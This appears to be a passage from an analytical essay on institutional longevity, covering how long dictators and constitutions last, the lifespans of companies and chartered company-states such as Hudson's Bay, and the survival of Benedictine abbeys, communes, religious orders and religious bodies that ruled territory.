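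*Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer*, a survival analysis of political leaders between 1875 and 2015, finds that removing term limits lowers a leader's risk of losing office by more than 40%. Leaders who reformed the constitution more than once stayed in office longer, by an average of ten years for authoritarian leaders and four for democratic ones. These figures probably overstate the effect of the reforms, because a leader must already be strong to abolish a term limit and must already have lasted some time to rewrite a constitution twice.

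Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), studied national constitutions since 1789 and estimated their life expectancy at 19 years. Thomas Jefferson had proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. In their data, constitutions lasted longer if more groups had taken part in making them and if they were more detailed and easier to amend.

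The United States constitution, in force since 1789, is the oldest surviving national constitution. It is short and very hard to amend. Both features usually shorten a constitution's life, but anyone who studied only this constitution would recommend them.

A constitution's lifespan is also a poor guide to how long anyone rules. A dictator may replace the constitution to stay in power, or leave it in force and ignore it. Geddes and colleagues included unwritten rules in their definition of a regime because so many autocracies hide the real rules behind democratic ones.

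### How much turnover comes from death

Generals could still overthrow a ruler who did not age, so it matters how many rulers died in office and how many lost power in other ways. In Kokkonen and Sundell's data, domestic enemies deposed about 35% of the 961 monarchs. Most of the others died in office, though some abdicated willingly or lost their thrones or their lives to foreign enemies.

Madarász and colleagues found a much higher share of natural deaths, 86% (582 of 673) among European rulers who lived to at least 40. But they recorded how rulers died, not how their reigns ended, so a king who lost his throne and died peacefully in exile counts as a natural death. They also counted deaths as natural when they had no information about the cause. Part of the difference is real, though, because their data start later and violence against rulers became less common. Kokkonen and Sundell cite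 the criminologist Manuel Eisner, who found that the murder rate among European monarchs fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth.

Modern dictators are more likely to lose power than to die in office. Svolik found that most dictators who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and that members of the ruling elite organised more than two thirds of these exits. On the politics site Good Authority, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, or slightly more than one a year. Geddes and colleagues' data imply about 70 dictatorships at any one time, so natural death removed roughly 1.7% of dictators a year.

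These deaths rarely brought down the regime. It was still in place a year later in 87% of the 79 cases, compared with 43% after all other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz conclude in *When Dictators Die* that the old age of many autocrats offers little hope of political change. Eleven of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69 years old in 2016.

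The contrast between 87% and 43% overstates how harmless these deaths are, because a coup or a civil war often aims to destroy the regime. An ordinary year is a better comparison. The average regime lasted about 14 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of ending of about 7%, so the 13% risk in the year after a dictator's death is nearly double the normal one. The 79 regimes were also a selected group, since a dictator can die of old age in office only if his regime has been secure enough to keep him there, so they might have been expected to do better than average.

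Regimes that depend more on their leader are more likely to fall when he dies. A researcher whom Meduza interviewed for *A very grim portrait* (2023) estimated that a personal dictatorship has about an 80% chance of surviving its leader's death, even when he has ruled for 20 years or more. By then, death in office is the most common way for such leaders to leave power.

In medieval and early modern Europe, a ruler's death could also start a war. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) says a monarch's death began a period of insecurity that lasted until a new one was firmly on the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell measured this effect in 28 states over 800 years. They looked only at natural deaths, because a violent death may be a result of conflict rather than its cause. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes their conclusion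 that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war and that hereditary succession rules reduced it.

### What if dictators did not age?

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. He described his method in a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He applied a Cox model to a database of political leaders to estimate how much factors such as age multiply the risk of losing power at each point in a leader's tenure. He then modelled a world in which the leaders stayed the same age. They remained in power four years longer, on average, than the actual average of about 12 years or slightly more.

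Sandberg said that a new dictator faces a high risk because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, stays fairly low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because he ages. Sandberg also said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most are brought down by the dangerous people around them.

The estimate has had more influence than its documentation justifies. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues cite it as evidence that succession may matter less than people think. Five years after the interview, they still described the results as forthcoming. In the interview, Sandberg gave no margin of error and did not say which leaders he had included.

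However, a calculation from the number of natural deaths gives a similar answer. An average tenure of 12 years means a leader has about an 8.3% chance of losing power each year. Subtracting the 1.7% due to natural death leaves 6.6%, or an average tenure of about 15 years. So ending natural death would add roughly three years if nothing else changed. Sandberg's figure could reasonably be higher, because leaders also weaken with age before they die, and others may be tempted to remove them.

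The economist Bryan Caplan thinks ageing matters far more. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, he argued in 2008 that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Wiblin and Harris also attribute to him the view that Joseph Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018 if he had not died.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Sandberg measured how long leaders keep their jobs, while Caplan mainly asked why regimes change their beliefs. Three years after Stalin died in 1953, his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him. Mao Zedong died in 1976, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping was opening the Chinese economy to markets. The Communist Party stayed in power in both countries, so both regimes would count as surviving in a study of regime survival. A leader's death can therefore change a regime's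 policies even if it rarely ends the regime.

Caplan's examples have a selection problem, though. The Soviet Union and communist China were among the few totalitarian regimes that lasted long enough to have several successions. Nazi Germany lost a war after 12 years, before it had a succession. Succession may be the main source of change in regimes that survive other threats, but it is not necessarily the main danger to a new regime.

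The two men do disagree about Stalin himself. To have an 80% chance of ruling for another 65 years, he would have needed a yearly risk of losing power of only about 0.34%, the rate at which whole empires ended in Ciliberti's study. That is half the rate at which domestic enemies removed kings under primogeniture. An ageless dictator with an average tenure of 16 years, as in Sandberg's model, would have less than a 2% chance of lasting that long. Stalin's chances were surely better than average, since he had ruled for decades and killed most of his rivals, but the records of other rulers don't support a figure as high as 80%.

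An average gain of four years could still include some very long reigns. If 2% of dictators gained 200 years each and the rest gained nothing, the average would also be four years. Existing data cannot rule this out, because every dictator in them was mortal and very few ruled for more than 40 years. For anyone worried about lock-in, the very long reigns matter more than the average.

Ending ageing would also add more years to the reigns of rulers who are unlikely to be deposed. European kings under primogeniture faced only 0.7 depositions per 100 years of rule. If deposition at that rate had been the only thing that could end their reigns, they would have ruled for about 135 years on average instead of 21.6. Under agnatic seniority, the average would have risen from nine years to 16. Modern dictators may be becoming safer too. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, finds that their average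 age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, partly because they live longer and partly because rivals have become less likely to remove them. If the risk of removal keeps falling, ending ageing would add more years to their rule than it would have in Sandberg's data.

All these calculations assume that people would behave the same way around an ageless ruler as around a mortal one. Kokkonen and Sundell's explanation of primogeniture gives a reason to doubt this, because a king's son could wait for his father to die, but an ageless king's son would have no such reason to be patient. On the other hand, an ageless king would not need an heir, and his supporters would not have to worry about what would happen to them after his death. Kokkonen and Sundell found that having no clear successor was less dangerous for a monarch than having one of about his own age, which suggests that an ageless ruler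 would be safest if he never named an heir. But ambitious ministers would also know that he would never die of old age, and some of them might try to depose or kill him.

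## How long companies last, including companies that governed

A company legally has no natural lifespan. It can replace its owners, directors and staff and remain the same company, so step 2 of the argument from old institutions applies to it as much as to Venice's Great Council. Yet companies listed on North American stock exchanges have a half-life of about ten years, the same as the reigns of Chinese emperors.

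### Listed companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) calculated that half-life in *The mortality of companies*, using the sales reports of 26,561 companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in their database and as dead when it stopped. A company's chance of dying in a given year was roughly the same however long it had been listed.

The estimated half-life depends on how researchers treat companies that have not yet ended. About a quarter of the sample was still reporting sales in 2009. Daepp and colleagues estimated a half-life of 7.0 years without these censored cases and, depending on the method, 10.5 to 11.9 years with them.

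Suppose ten companies start together and an observer watches them for ten years. Five close, after five years on average, and five stay open. The ten companies existed for a combined 75 years (25 for those that closed and 50 for the rest), so the hazard is 5/75, or 6.7% a year, which implies an average life of 15 years. Counting only the companies that closed would give an average of five years. In the real data, dividing closures by total years of existence gives a hazard of 5.8% a year and the half-life of 11.9 years.

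The database also had a bias in the other direction. Almost no companies died in its first 20 years, and every company present in 1950 lasted at least 19 years, which suggests that many early failures are missing. Daepp and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from 1975 onwards, and the half-life changed by less than two years because the early decades contain few of the companies.

Few of these "deaths" were business failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of them, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. Excluding mergers and acquisitions would lower a hazard of 5.8% to 3.2% and raise the half-life to about 22 years. Counting only bankruptcies and liquidations would raise it to about 150 years. That is surely too long, because the database gives the cause of another 28% of deaths only as "other".

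When a company is acquired, its board no longer has the final say. In measuring how long rule lasts, a takeover therefore counts as an ending, as a coup does for a state, even though it may be good news for investors or employees. This makes the shorter half-life the better guide.

### How the risk changes with age

Daepp and colleagues measured each company's lifespan from its first appearance in the stock market data, often years after its founding. Most weak companies have failed by then, and a newly listed company has usually just raised money. Figures for new businesses show a much higher risk of early failure.

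The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 569,419 business establishments that opened in March 1994 and found that 79.6% were still open a year later and 18.0% were still open in 2017. Sherwood News (2025) gives more recent figures from the same agency. Of the businesses that opened in March 2019, 51.6% lasted five years. Of those that have opened since 1994, about a third lasted ten years, a fifth lasted twenty and 13% lasted thirty. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

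| Age of business | Still open at the end of the period | Average risk of closing per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 20% |
| 1 to 5 years | 52% | 10% |
| 5 to 10 years | About 33% | 8% |
| 10 to 20 years | About 20% | 5% |
| 20 to 30 years | 13% | 4% |

The rows come from different cohorts, so the rates are approximate, but the fall is too large to be explained by the difference in dates. The agency's *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024) reports nearly the same ten-year survival for a later cohort. An establishment is a single workplace, so when a chain closes one shop, that counts as a death. In the United Kingdom, 280,000 businesses of all ages died in 2024, or 9.8% of the total, according to the Office for National Statistics.

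Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, argue that, as in humans, a company's risk of dying first falls and then rises, with the fall lasting 20 to 30 years. The evidence for the fall is good. In American data from 1947 to 1954, the yearly risk was roughly 0.48 divided by the company's age, or 24% at two years and 5% at ten. In more recent data, the risk falls more slowly with age.

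Their evidence for the later rise is much weaker. They compared the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, in 1984 and 2021, and studied 53 companies that had dropped out and ceased to exist, including those taken over. The lifespans ranged from 13 years, for an oil company, to 259, for a brewery. The sample leaves out the 1984 members that were still in the index in 2021. It would also make companies seem more likely to end as they aged even if the risk were the same at every age, because a company could enter the sample only by surviving until 1984. A company founded in 1750, for example, could not have ended before the age of 234, so counting it among the companies at risk at 20 or 50 makes the risk at those ages look too low.

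Richmond and Roehner also offer a model to explain the pattern. A company has p parts, such as finance and production, and each part lasts for a random time between 0 and 1. A young company ends when its first part fails and a mature one when its last part does. The proportion of young companies that end at age x is then

p(1 − x)^(p−1)

which falls with age. But this is a proportion of all the companies that started, and the hazard counts only those that still exist. Dividing by the share still existing, (1 − x)^p, gives a hazard of p/(1 − x), which rises. So the model does not account for the falling risk among young companies. Simple sorting would, since fragile businesses close first, and so might learning by the businesses that stay open.

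### Very old firms

If companies face a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of disappearing at every age, extreme old age is almost impossible. Daepp and colleagues used a hazard of about 10% a year, which makes the chance of lasting t years e^(−0.1t). That chance is about 4.5 in 100,000 for 100 years and 2 in a billion for 200 years. If the world has 100 million companies, about 4,500 should reach 100 years and none 200.

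That hazard is close to the one they found when they left out companies that were still operating. When they included those companies, the hazard was 5.8%, at which about 300,000 companies would reach 100 years, 900 would reach 200 and three would reach 300. Both sets of figures are too high because they assume that people founded as many companies centuries ago as they do today.

Even so, far more old firms exist than we would expect at the lower hazard of 5.8% a year. In 2008 the Bank of Korea counted 5,586 companies more than 200 years old in 41 countries, 3,146 of them in Japan. For that many to survive at that hazard, the Japanese would have had to found about 340 million firms by 1808, when the country had around 30 million people. Luck alone therefore cannot explain these firms' survival if they all faced the same risk as listed companies.

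Part of the explanation may be that most very old firms are small family businesses such as inns, sake brewers and confectioners. Nobody can buy such a firm against the family's wishes, a risk that listed companies face. Japanese business families have also often adopted a capable son-in-law or employee as heir. This would have protected them against the family line dying out, which caused about half the endings among German territories. But we do not know how many failed firms were run the same way. Daepp and colleagues think cohort data for such old firms are almost certainly unavailable.

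The most famous example is Kongo Gumi, an Osaka temple builder that tradition dates to AD 578. At a mortality rate of 5.8% a year, a firm would have about one chance in 10^36 of lasting as long. Kongo Gumi went into liquidation in 2006, and the Takamatsu construction group bought its assets. Takamatsu still builds temples under the old name, so a list of surviving firms might include Kongo Gumi even though the Kongo family no longer controls it.

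### Companies that governed

Between the seventeenth and twentieth centuries, some companies also ruled territory. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes companies owned by private investors that could wage war, collect taxes and try criminals. European governments granted them these powers by charter, usually along with a trading monopoly, because early modern states were too weak to project much force across an ocean. By the late eighteenth century, the Dutch East India Company's governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. The English East India Company eventually ruled a fifth of the world's population.

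The table lists ten of them.

| Company | Chartered | Stopped governing | Company ended | Main cause of the loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | 1600 | 1858 | 1874 | The British Crown took over India after the rebellion of 1857 |
| Dutch East India Company | 1602 | 1799 | 1799 | Administration and war cost more than trade brought in |
| Virginia Company | 1606 | 1624 | 1624 | Debt, feuds and deaths in the colony; an English court annulled the charter |
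| Danish East India Company | 1616 | 1650 | 1650 | Too little capital and near-total dependence on the king |
| Dutch West India Company | 1621 | 1792 | 1792 | A ruinous war for Brazil, then long dependence on the Dutch state |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1670 | 1870 | 2025 | Canada took over its land, partly from fear of American expansion |
| Royal African Company | 1672 | 1752 | 1752 | Debt; Parliament gave its forts to another company |
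| Russian-American Company | 1799 | 1867 | 1881 | Russia sold Alaska to the United States |
| Imperial British East Africa Company | 1888 | 1895 | 1895 | Lack of money; Britain took over |
| British South Africa Company | 1889 | 1924 | 1965 | Years of losses; settlers and the British government took over |

The ten companies held governing powers for a combined 1,068 years, an average of one loss of power every 107 years, or a yearly risk of about 0.9%. This is close to the rate at which Chinese dynasties ended and more than twice the rate for German territories. The true risk is probably higher, because most of these companies are well known. *The coromandel trade of the Danish East India Company, 1618–1649* (2011) points out that historians have concentrated on the English and Dutch East India Companies, which were only the most successful of "a whole host" of chartered companies.

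In the eighteenth century, the French economist André Morellet made the opposite mistake of looking only at failures. He listed 55 companies founded for foreign trade since 1600 and claimed that all of them had failed through mismanagement despite their monopolies. The list included a few that had not failed and omitted several that had. Even a perfect list of failures could not show how often companies failed, since it would leave out the companies that succeeded.

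Some of the dates also rely on a generous definition of company rule. The English East India Company nearly went bankrupt in the early 1770s, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and helped choose its governor-general. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board, and later acts removed its trading monopolies. The directors and the company's army remained until 1858, but the company's rule would be 74 years shorter if the 1784 act were counted as capture by the government.

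Phillips and Sharman give good reasons to think that permanence helped these companies at first. Merchants had previously pooled money for one voyage at a time, and a single bad voyage could ruin them. A company with permanent capital could absorb the loss, wait for prices to recover and build alliances with local rulers over many years. This supports Harrington's point about a body that is its own heir. But all ten companies could replace their directors, and the British company in East Africa still lost power after seven years.

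Phillips and Sharman also compare the successful companies with failed imitations, as Geddes recommended. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal wanted private money but would not give investors control. French kings promised shareholders their capital would be safe, then broke the promise. The Portuguese crown used the threat of the Inquisition to make Jewish converts invest in its Brazil Company. Phillips and Sharman conclude that the English and Dutch companies did better because their governments left them alone.

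In the late nineteenth century, European governments again chartered companies to rule colonies, in some cases copying the old charters word for word. Several of the companies handed over their territories within a few years, and others kept operating at a loss. The old design had worked only while the governments behind it were weak, and by this time steady taxes and professional officials allowed them to rule distant places directly.

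In almost every case, the main danger to a company's rule was the government that had granted its powers. The grant did not last long once that government was strong enough to rule directly or the company needed rescuing. The Hudson's Bay Company held on for two centuries partly because few people wanted its land. Ice kept ships out of the bay for most of the year, which may have protected the company as the lagoon protected Venice. For a long time the company also needed only a small staff and little capital.

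### The end of Hudson's Bay

In 2020, Phillips and Sharman called Hudson's Bay the most successful company-state in terms of longevity, because it still existed. The historian David Armitage wrote in the TLS in 2021 that most such companies were extinct but that this one survived as a chain of department stores. Both statements were correct at the time, but the company was then a censored case, meaning that its full lifespan could not be known until it ended, as it now has.

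CKPG Today's *A timeline of how Hudson's Bay has been winding down* (2025) reports that the company filed for protection from its creditors on 7 March 2025 and closed its last stores on 1 June, 355 years after its founding. It owed more than C$1 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Canada's iconic Hudson's Bay to close final 6 stores in historic exit*. Canadian Tire, a retailer, agreed to pay C$30 million for the Hudson's Bay name, coat of arms and striped blanket pattern. In August, what remained of the company became a numbered corporation.

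The 1670 charter went to auction separately. CP24's *Public asked to shape future of Hudson's Bay royal charter* (2026) reports that two wealthy families bought it for C$18 million and gave it to three museums and an archive, which began consulting the public about its future in November 2026. A future historian could therefore find the company's name, charter and legal successor in three different places, but none would be a working Hudson's Bay Company.

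Only the Hudson's Bay Company's first 200 years are relevant to the question of lasting rule, because it was an ordinary business after 1870. Those two centuries are not evidence that its subjects were content. The charter covered roughly a third of what is now Canada, and Bickis (2026), in *HBC Royal Charter welcomed in ceremony at Manitoba Museum*, quotes the First Nations leader Ovide Mercredi's objection that the king had granted the land as if it were empty.

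### Advice from long-lived companies

Business writers often study successful old companies to find out what others should copy. One of the best-known examples is *Built to Last* (1994), by Jim Collins and Jerry Porras. They asked chief executives to name visionary companies, chose 18 founded before 1950, and paired each with a rival of about the same age. They concluded that the visionary companies had firm core values, bold goals and a habit of promoting insiders. A dollar invested in these companies in 1926 would have grown to $6,356 by 1990, compared with $955 in the rivals and $415 in the market as a whole.

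The comparison with rivals makes this a better study than most, but the rivals had survived for decades too. The visionary companies had also earned their reputations through the success that the book set out to explain. In *The Halo Effect* (2007), Phil Rosenzweig, a professor of management, argued that people tend to praise a company's culture and leadership because the company is doing well. Much of the evidence for the companies' habits came from press articles and interviews, which would have had this bias.

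Rosenzweig also checked how the visionary companies did after 1990, when the study's data ended. Fewer than half beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over either the next five years or the next ten. If the habits had caused the earlier returns, most of the companies should have kept beating the index, unless they had abandoned the habits or their share prices already reflected the habits' value.

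The book's choices look better when judged by survival instead of share returns. Boeing absorbed its paired rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997, and Walmart's rival, Ames, went into liquidation in 2002. But Boeing and Walmart were already much larger than those rivals when Collins and Porras chose them, and size may have protected them whatever their values were. Daepp and colleagues found that companies tended to last longer if they were larger when they entered the database.

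## Religious orders, monasteries and churches that ruled

Few institutions have lasted as long as monasteries. Chinese dynasties had a half-life of 67 years, compared with nearly four centuries for Benedictine abbeys in southern Germany and Switzerland. An abbey replaces members who die, as Venice's Great Council did, so it doesn't depend on a family producing an heir. Because the papacy is also a religious body, abbeys and religious orders are a fairer comparison for it than empires are.

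### Benedictine abbeys

In *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008) asked whether companies could learn from monks how to keep their managers in check. They used historical chronicles to identify 133 Benedictine men's abbeys in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, with a mean lifetime of 604 years. But for abbeys that closed and reopened, that figure adds the separate periods together. Metten, in Bavaria, began in 766, fell to Hungarian raiders in the tenth century, reopened in 1157, closed in 1803 and opened again in 1840.

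The researchers therefore made a stricter count, starting in the year 1000. They ignored temporary closures but counted an abbey that reopened after a complete closure as a new one. This gave 150 foundations with a mean lifetime of 463 years, which Rost (2010), the journal version, rounds up to almost 500.

| What happened | Foundations | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 287 years |
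| Outside forces closed it | 79 | 568 years |
| The monks closed it voluntarily | 6 | 540 years |
| Mismanagement, including debt and lack of recruits | 20 | 387 years |
| It became a collegiate church | 11 | 313 years |
| Hostile takeover or other loss of control | 9 | 325 years |

Outside forces ended 53% of the foundations, and internal failures (the last three rows) ended just over a quarter. The 150 foundations existed for about 69,000 years in total, which gives a yearly closure risk of 0.18% and a half-life of about 385 years. The risk for German territories was more than twice as high.

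Many abbeys closed during the Reformation, and many more in the early nineteenth century, when governments seized monasteries and their property. According to the dates in the study's appendix, 68 of the abbeys were open in 1800, and 58 of those had closed by 1812. Only six of the study's 25 surviving abbeys date from before 1800. The rest are later foundations or revivals, so the survivors are younger on average than the abbeys that closed.

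Rost and colleagues were right to count an abbey as ended when it became a collegiate church, whose clergy could own private property and live more freely. Ellwangen became one in 1460 and lasted until 1802. Counting by name alone would credit the monastery with more than a thousand years, including the 342 after it became a collegiate church.

The stricter count starts in 1000, which leaves out 14 early abbeys that lasted only 171 years on average. It also lowers the mean by cutting off the first centuries of many older abbeys. The chronicles may omit even more short-lived abbeys. Of the 68 abbeys in the appendix that began between 1000 and 1500, only one closed within a century. At a steady risk of 0.18% a year, about 11 would have closed. Young abbeys may have been unusually safe, but the study covers only independent abbeys, and a small community that gave up after ten years may never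 have become independent. Wand raised the same doubt about young states.

Rost and colleagues attribute the abbeys' long lives to their governance. The monks took part in decisions and lived by a written rule, and umbrella organisations inspected the houses from outside. Their explanation may well be right, but the abbeys that failed had much the same arrangements. The researchers studied a single order because governance varies between orders, but this removed the variation they needed to test their explanation.

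### American communes

American communes are useful here because researchers have recorded many that failed within a few years and can compare religious communes with secular ones. Stephan and Stephan (1973) studied 143 communes that existed between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious communes, 63% lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. That corresponds to a yearly risk of failure of about 4.5% for religious communes and 16% for secular ones. Sosis (2000) found a similar gap among 200 communes, with secular ones up to four times as likely as religious ones to fail in a given year.

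Religious communes may have outlasted secular ones because they asked more of their members. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, rituals and taboos deter people who want the benefits of a group without contributing, because only committed members will put up with them. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this on 83 nineteenth-century communes by counting the demands each one made, such as giving up alcohol or private property. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but extra demands made no clear difference among secular communes. Religious communes still lasted longer than secular ones after accounting for their stricter rules.

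It is unclear whether strict rules help communes last, because a commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules and leaves more documents describing them. Communes that collapsed in their first year may have had equally strict written rules.

In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), Bader, Mencken and Parker challenged the idea that religion helps communes survive. They followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000, using directories that communes join voluntarily. Of the religious communes, 86% survived, compared with 78% of the others. Once the researchers adjusted for size, age, land ownership and several other factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Joining fees and shared income, two fairly costly demands, also had no significant effect. Larger and older communes were more likely to survive, and owning their land multiplied the odds of survival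 by about 2.5.

Bader and colleagues concluded that religion has no simple, direct effect, but their results don't firmly support that conclusion. Before adjustment, the odds of survival were about 1.8 times as high for religious communes as for other communes. After adjustment they were about 1.5 times as high, but missing information had cut the sample to 233, so a real effect of that size could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. Adjusting for age may also hide part of religion's effect, because religious communes were older on average, possibly because religion had helped them last.

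The study also shows how much missing cases can matter. The researchers started with 550 communes but excluded 96 whose fate they could not determine. Of the rest, 19% had disbanded. If all 96 had disbanded too, the share would be 33%. Communes that formed and broke up between two editions of the directory never entered the sample.

Kitts (2009), in *Paradise Lost*, analysed American communes from 1609 to 1965 and found strong evidence both that communes become safer as they gain experience (maturation) and that they become more fragile as they age (senescence).

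Even if religion reduces the risk of failure by three quarters, as the nineteenth-century figures suggest, it cannot explain why the abbeys lasted so long, because religious communes still failed at about 25 times the abbeys' rate. The abbeys usually had large estates and a church that could send help or new monks, while many communes had a rented farm and a charismatic founder. Some of the difference must also come from the records, which are much fuller for communes that failed early.

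### The life cycle of religious orders

An abbey can close while its order carries on elsewhere, so orders need a separate count. The best-known is in *Vie et mort des ordres religieux* ("Life and death of religious orders", 1972) by Raymond Hostie, a Belgian Jesuit. According to the summary of his theory in Rocca (2017), *Ciclo di vita degli istituti religiosi*, an order takes 10 to 20 years to form and at least twice as long to consolidate. It then grows for about a century, holds steady for another, and declines over 50 to 100 years. The whole cycle lasts 250 to 350 years.

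Hostie reached this figure partly by leaving out the shortest-lived and longest-lived foundations. His cycle applies only to those that survived their first years. He knew that the Benedictines, Franciscans, Dominicans, Augustinians and Jesuits were all older than 350 years, but he treated them as exceptions that had changed or refounded themselves. Excluding both groups is bound to leave middling lifespans.

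Rocca collects other objections. The historian Jean-Claude Guy pointed out that the modern idea of a religious institute, with a central superior, makes no sense for the fourth and fifth centuries. The sociologist Giuseppe Scarvaglieri thought that Hostie had fitted his theory to events after the fact. The Franciscans, Dominicans and other mendicant orders, whose friars lived on alms, did not follow a single rise and fall either. According to a timeline from NACMS, a Marianist study centre, these orders had 75,000 men in 1325, 47,000 in 1400, after the Black Death, and 90,000 in 1500.

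Hostie also counted 276 orders founded between the fourth and twentieth centuries, 99 of which had been abolished, according to *Transitus* (2023), a study of how religious communities die. The other 64% still existed, but this is not a survival rate for any particular age, because some of the orders were centuries older than others.

The total of 276 is also far too low for all Catholic orders. Hostie studied only men's orders and did not examine the nineteenth and twentieth centuries in detail. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports about 600 new orders in nineteenth-century Europe alone, many of them orders of teaching sisters.

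Recently founded American communities give some idea of the risk in the early years. The Cushwa Center's *Preserving Our Story* reports that at least 200 new religious communities have formed in the United States since 1965. Nearly half of those that existed in 1998 had since disappeared, and many others had probably broken up before anyone began counting. If the recorded losses took about 20 years, the yearly risk was roughly 3%, well above the abbeys' 0.18% and not far below that of nineteenth-century religious communes.

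Many of the orders that Hostie counted as alive may not last much longer. The Catholic Herald (2026) reports that several hundred American orders of nuns will probably disappear within a few decades. *Transitus* describes a guide to closing down published by the Dutch conference of religious orders. In the guide, the conference asks members to imagine their community twelve years ahead and consider whether anyone will still be able to run it.

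Writers often attribute the survival of the great orders to a broad purpose, such as preaching the gospel. igNation's *In Response to “Surviving Catastrophe” (2)* (2014) contrasts them with a medieval brotherhood of bridge builders, who faded away after building enough bridges. A narrow purpose plausibly explains the brotherhood's end, but many extinct orders must also have wanted to preach the gospel, so a broad purpose cannot be enough for an order to survive.

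### The Templars and the Jesuits

A powerful order could also end suddenly. The Templars, a military order that began in Jerusalem in about 1119, owned estates across Europe and acted as bankers to kings. Philip IV of France, who owed them money, arrested the French Templars in 1307, and Pope Clement V suppressed the order in 1312. Most of its property went to a rival order, the Knights of St John. In Portugal, the king used the Templars' estates to set up a new Order of Christ, so the Portuguese branch could be counted either as having ended or as having survived under a new name.

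Pope Clement XIV suppressed the 233-year-old Jesuit order on 21 July 1773, after years of pressure from the Catholic monarchies (Schmiedl, *Religious Orders as Transnational Networks of the Catholic Church*). Catherine the Great of Russia, who was not Catholic, refused to publish the pope's decree, and a small group of Jesuits carried on under her protection until Pius VII restored the order in 1814. A historian writing in 1800 would have listed the Jesuits among the failures. The two orders had each survived for about two centuries when a pope suppressed them, and neither their age nor their ability to replace members protected them.

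### Religious bodies that governed territory

Most abbeys and orders ruled little beyond their own estates. The closest comparisons for the papacy as a ruler are other religious bodies that governed territory.

| Body and territory | Began to rule | Lost rule | What happened to the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papacy, central Italy | 756 | 1870 | Survives; has ruled Vatican City since 1929 |
| Prince-bishops, Holy Roman Empire | Mostly 10th to 13th centuries | Some after the Reformation, nearly all the rest by 1803 | Most Catholic dioceses survived; several that turned Protestant did not |
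| Teutonic Order, Prussia | About 1230 | 1525 | Survives as a small Catholic order based in Vienna |
| Knights of St John, Rhodes | About 1310 | 1522 | Moved to Malta |
| Knights of St John, Malta | 1530 | 1798 | Survives in Rome as the Order of Malta |
| Caliphate, Middle East | 632 | 945 | Lasted, with gaps and rival claimants, until 1924 |

Each of these losses happened differently. The Teutonic Order lost Prussia when its own elected grand master, Albert of Brandenburg, became a Lutheran and turned the order's state into a duchy for his family. The Knights of St John lost Rhodes to an Ottoman siege and Malta to Bonaparte, who landed there a year after ending the Venetian Republic.

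The rule of the caliphs, Muhammad's successors as leaders of the Muslim community, is the hardest to date. In 945 a family of military commanders, the Buyids, took Baghdad and left the caliph in office with little power. Later caliphs regained control of part of Iraq, but the Mongols killed the last of them in Baghdad in 1258. A line of powerless caliphs then lived in Cairo under the Mamluk sultans until 1517. The Ottoman sultans later used the title while ruling an empire of their own. Turkey abolished the sultanate in 1922 and kept a caliph without a state, but abolished the caliphate too 16 months later.

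The prince-bishoprics could not die out with a family, because the office passed by election or appointment, but their neighbours could still take their land. The archbishops of Magdeburg lost both their church and their state after the Reformation, and in 1803 secular princes divided up most of the remaining church territories. Cologne, Würzburg and Salzburg still have Catholic bishops, but they no longer rule as princes.

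### Whether giving up power helped

In this table, religious bodies usually outlive their rule, but the table lists famous cases, and a body is more likely to be famous if it still exists. Hardly any religious body governs a country today, so almost every surviving body that once ruled has outlived its rule. The pattern needs to be tested on less familiar cases.

| Body and territory | Period of rule | What happened to the body |
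|---|---|---|
| Nizari Ismailis, Alamut in Persia | 1090–1256 | Survives under the Aga Khan |
| Sword Brothers, Livonia | About 1207–1237 | Absorbed by the Teutonic Order after a defeat |
| Anabaptists of Münster | 1534–1535 | Destroyed, though other Anabaptists survived |
| Dalai Lamas, Tibet | 1642–1959, with long gaps | Survives in exile |
| Taiping movement, southern China | 1851–1864 | Destroyed |
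| Mahdists, Sudan | 1885–1898 | Survives as a religious movement |

Three of these six bodies ceased to exist when their rule ended or soon after. The six are not a complete count either, but they show how easily a list of famous cases can mislead. The periods of rule in the first table average about 440 years, excluding the prince-bishops because they are a whole group. That average corresponds to a 0.23% yearly risk of losing power. Adding these six cases lowers the average to about 250 years and raises the risk to 0.40%, the same as for the German territories. A full count would probably raise the risk further, since historians tend to classify the briefest religious governments as revolts.

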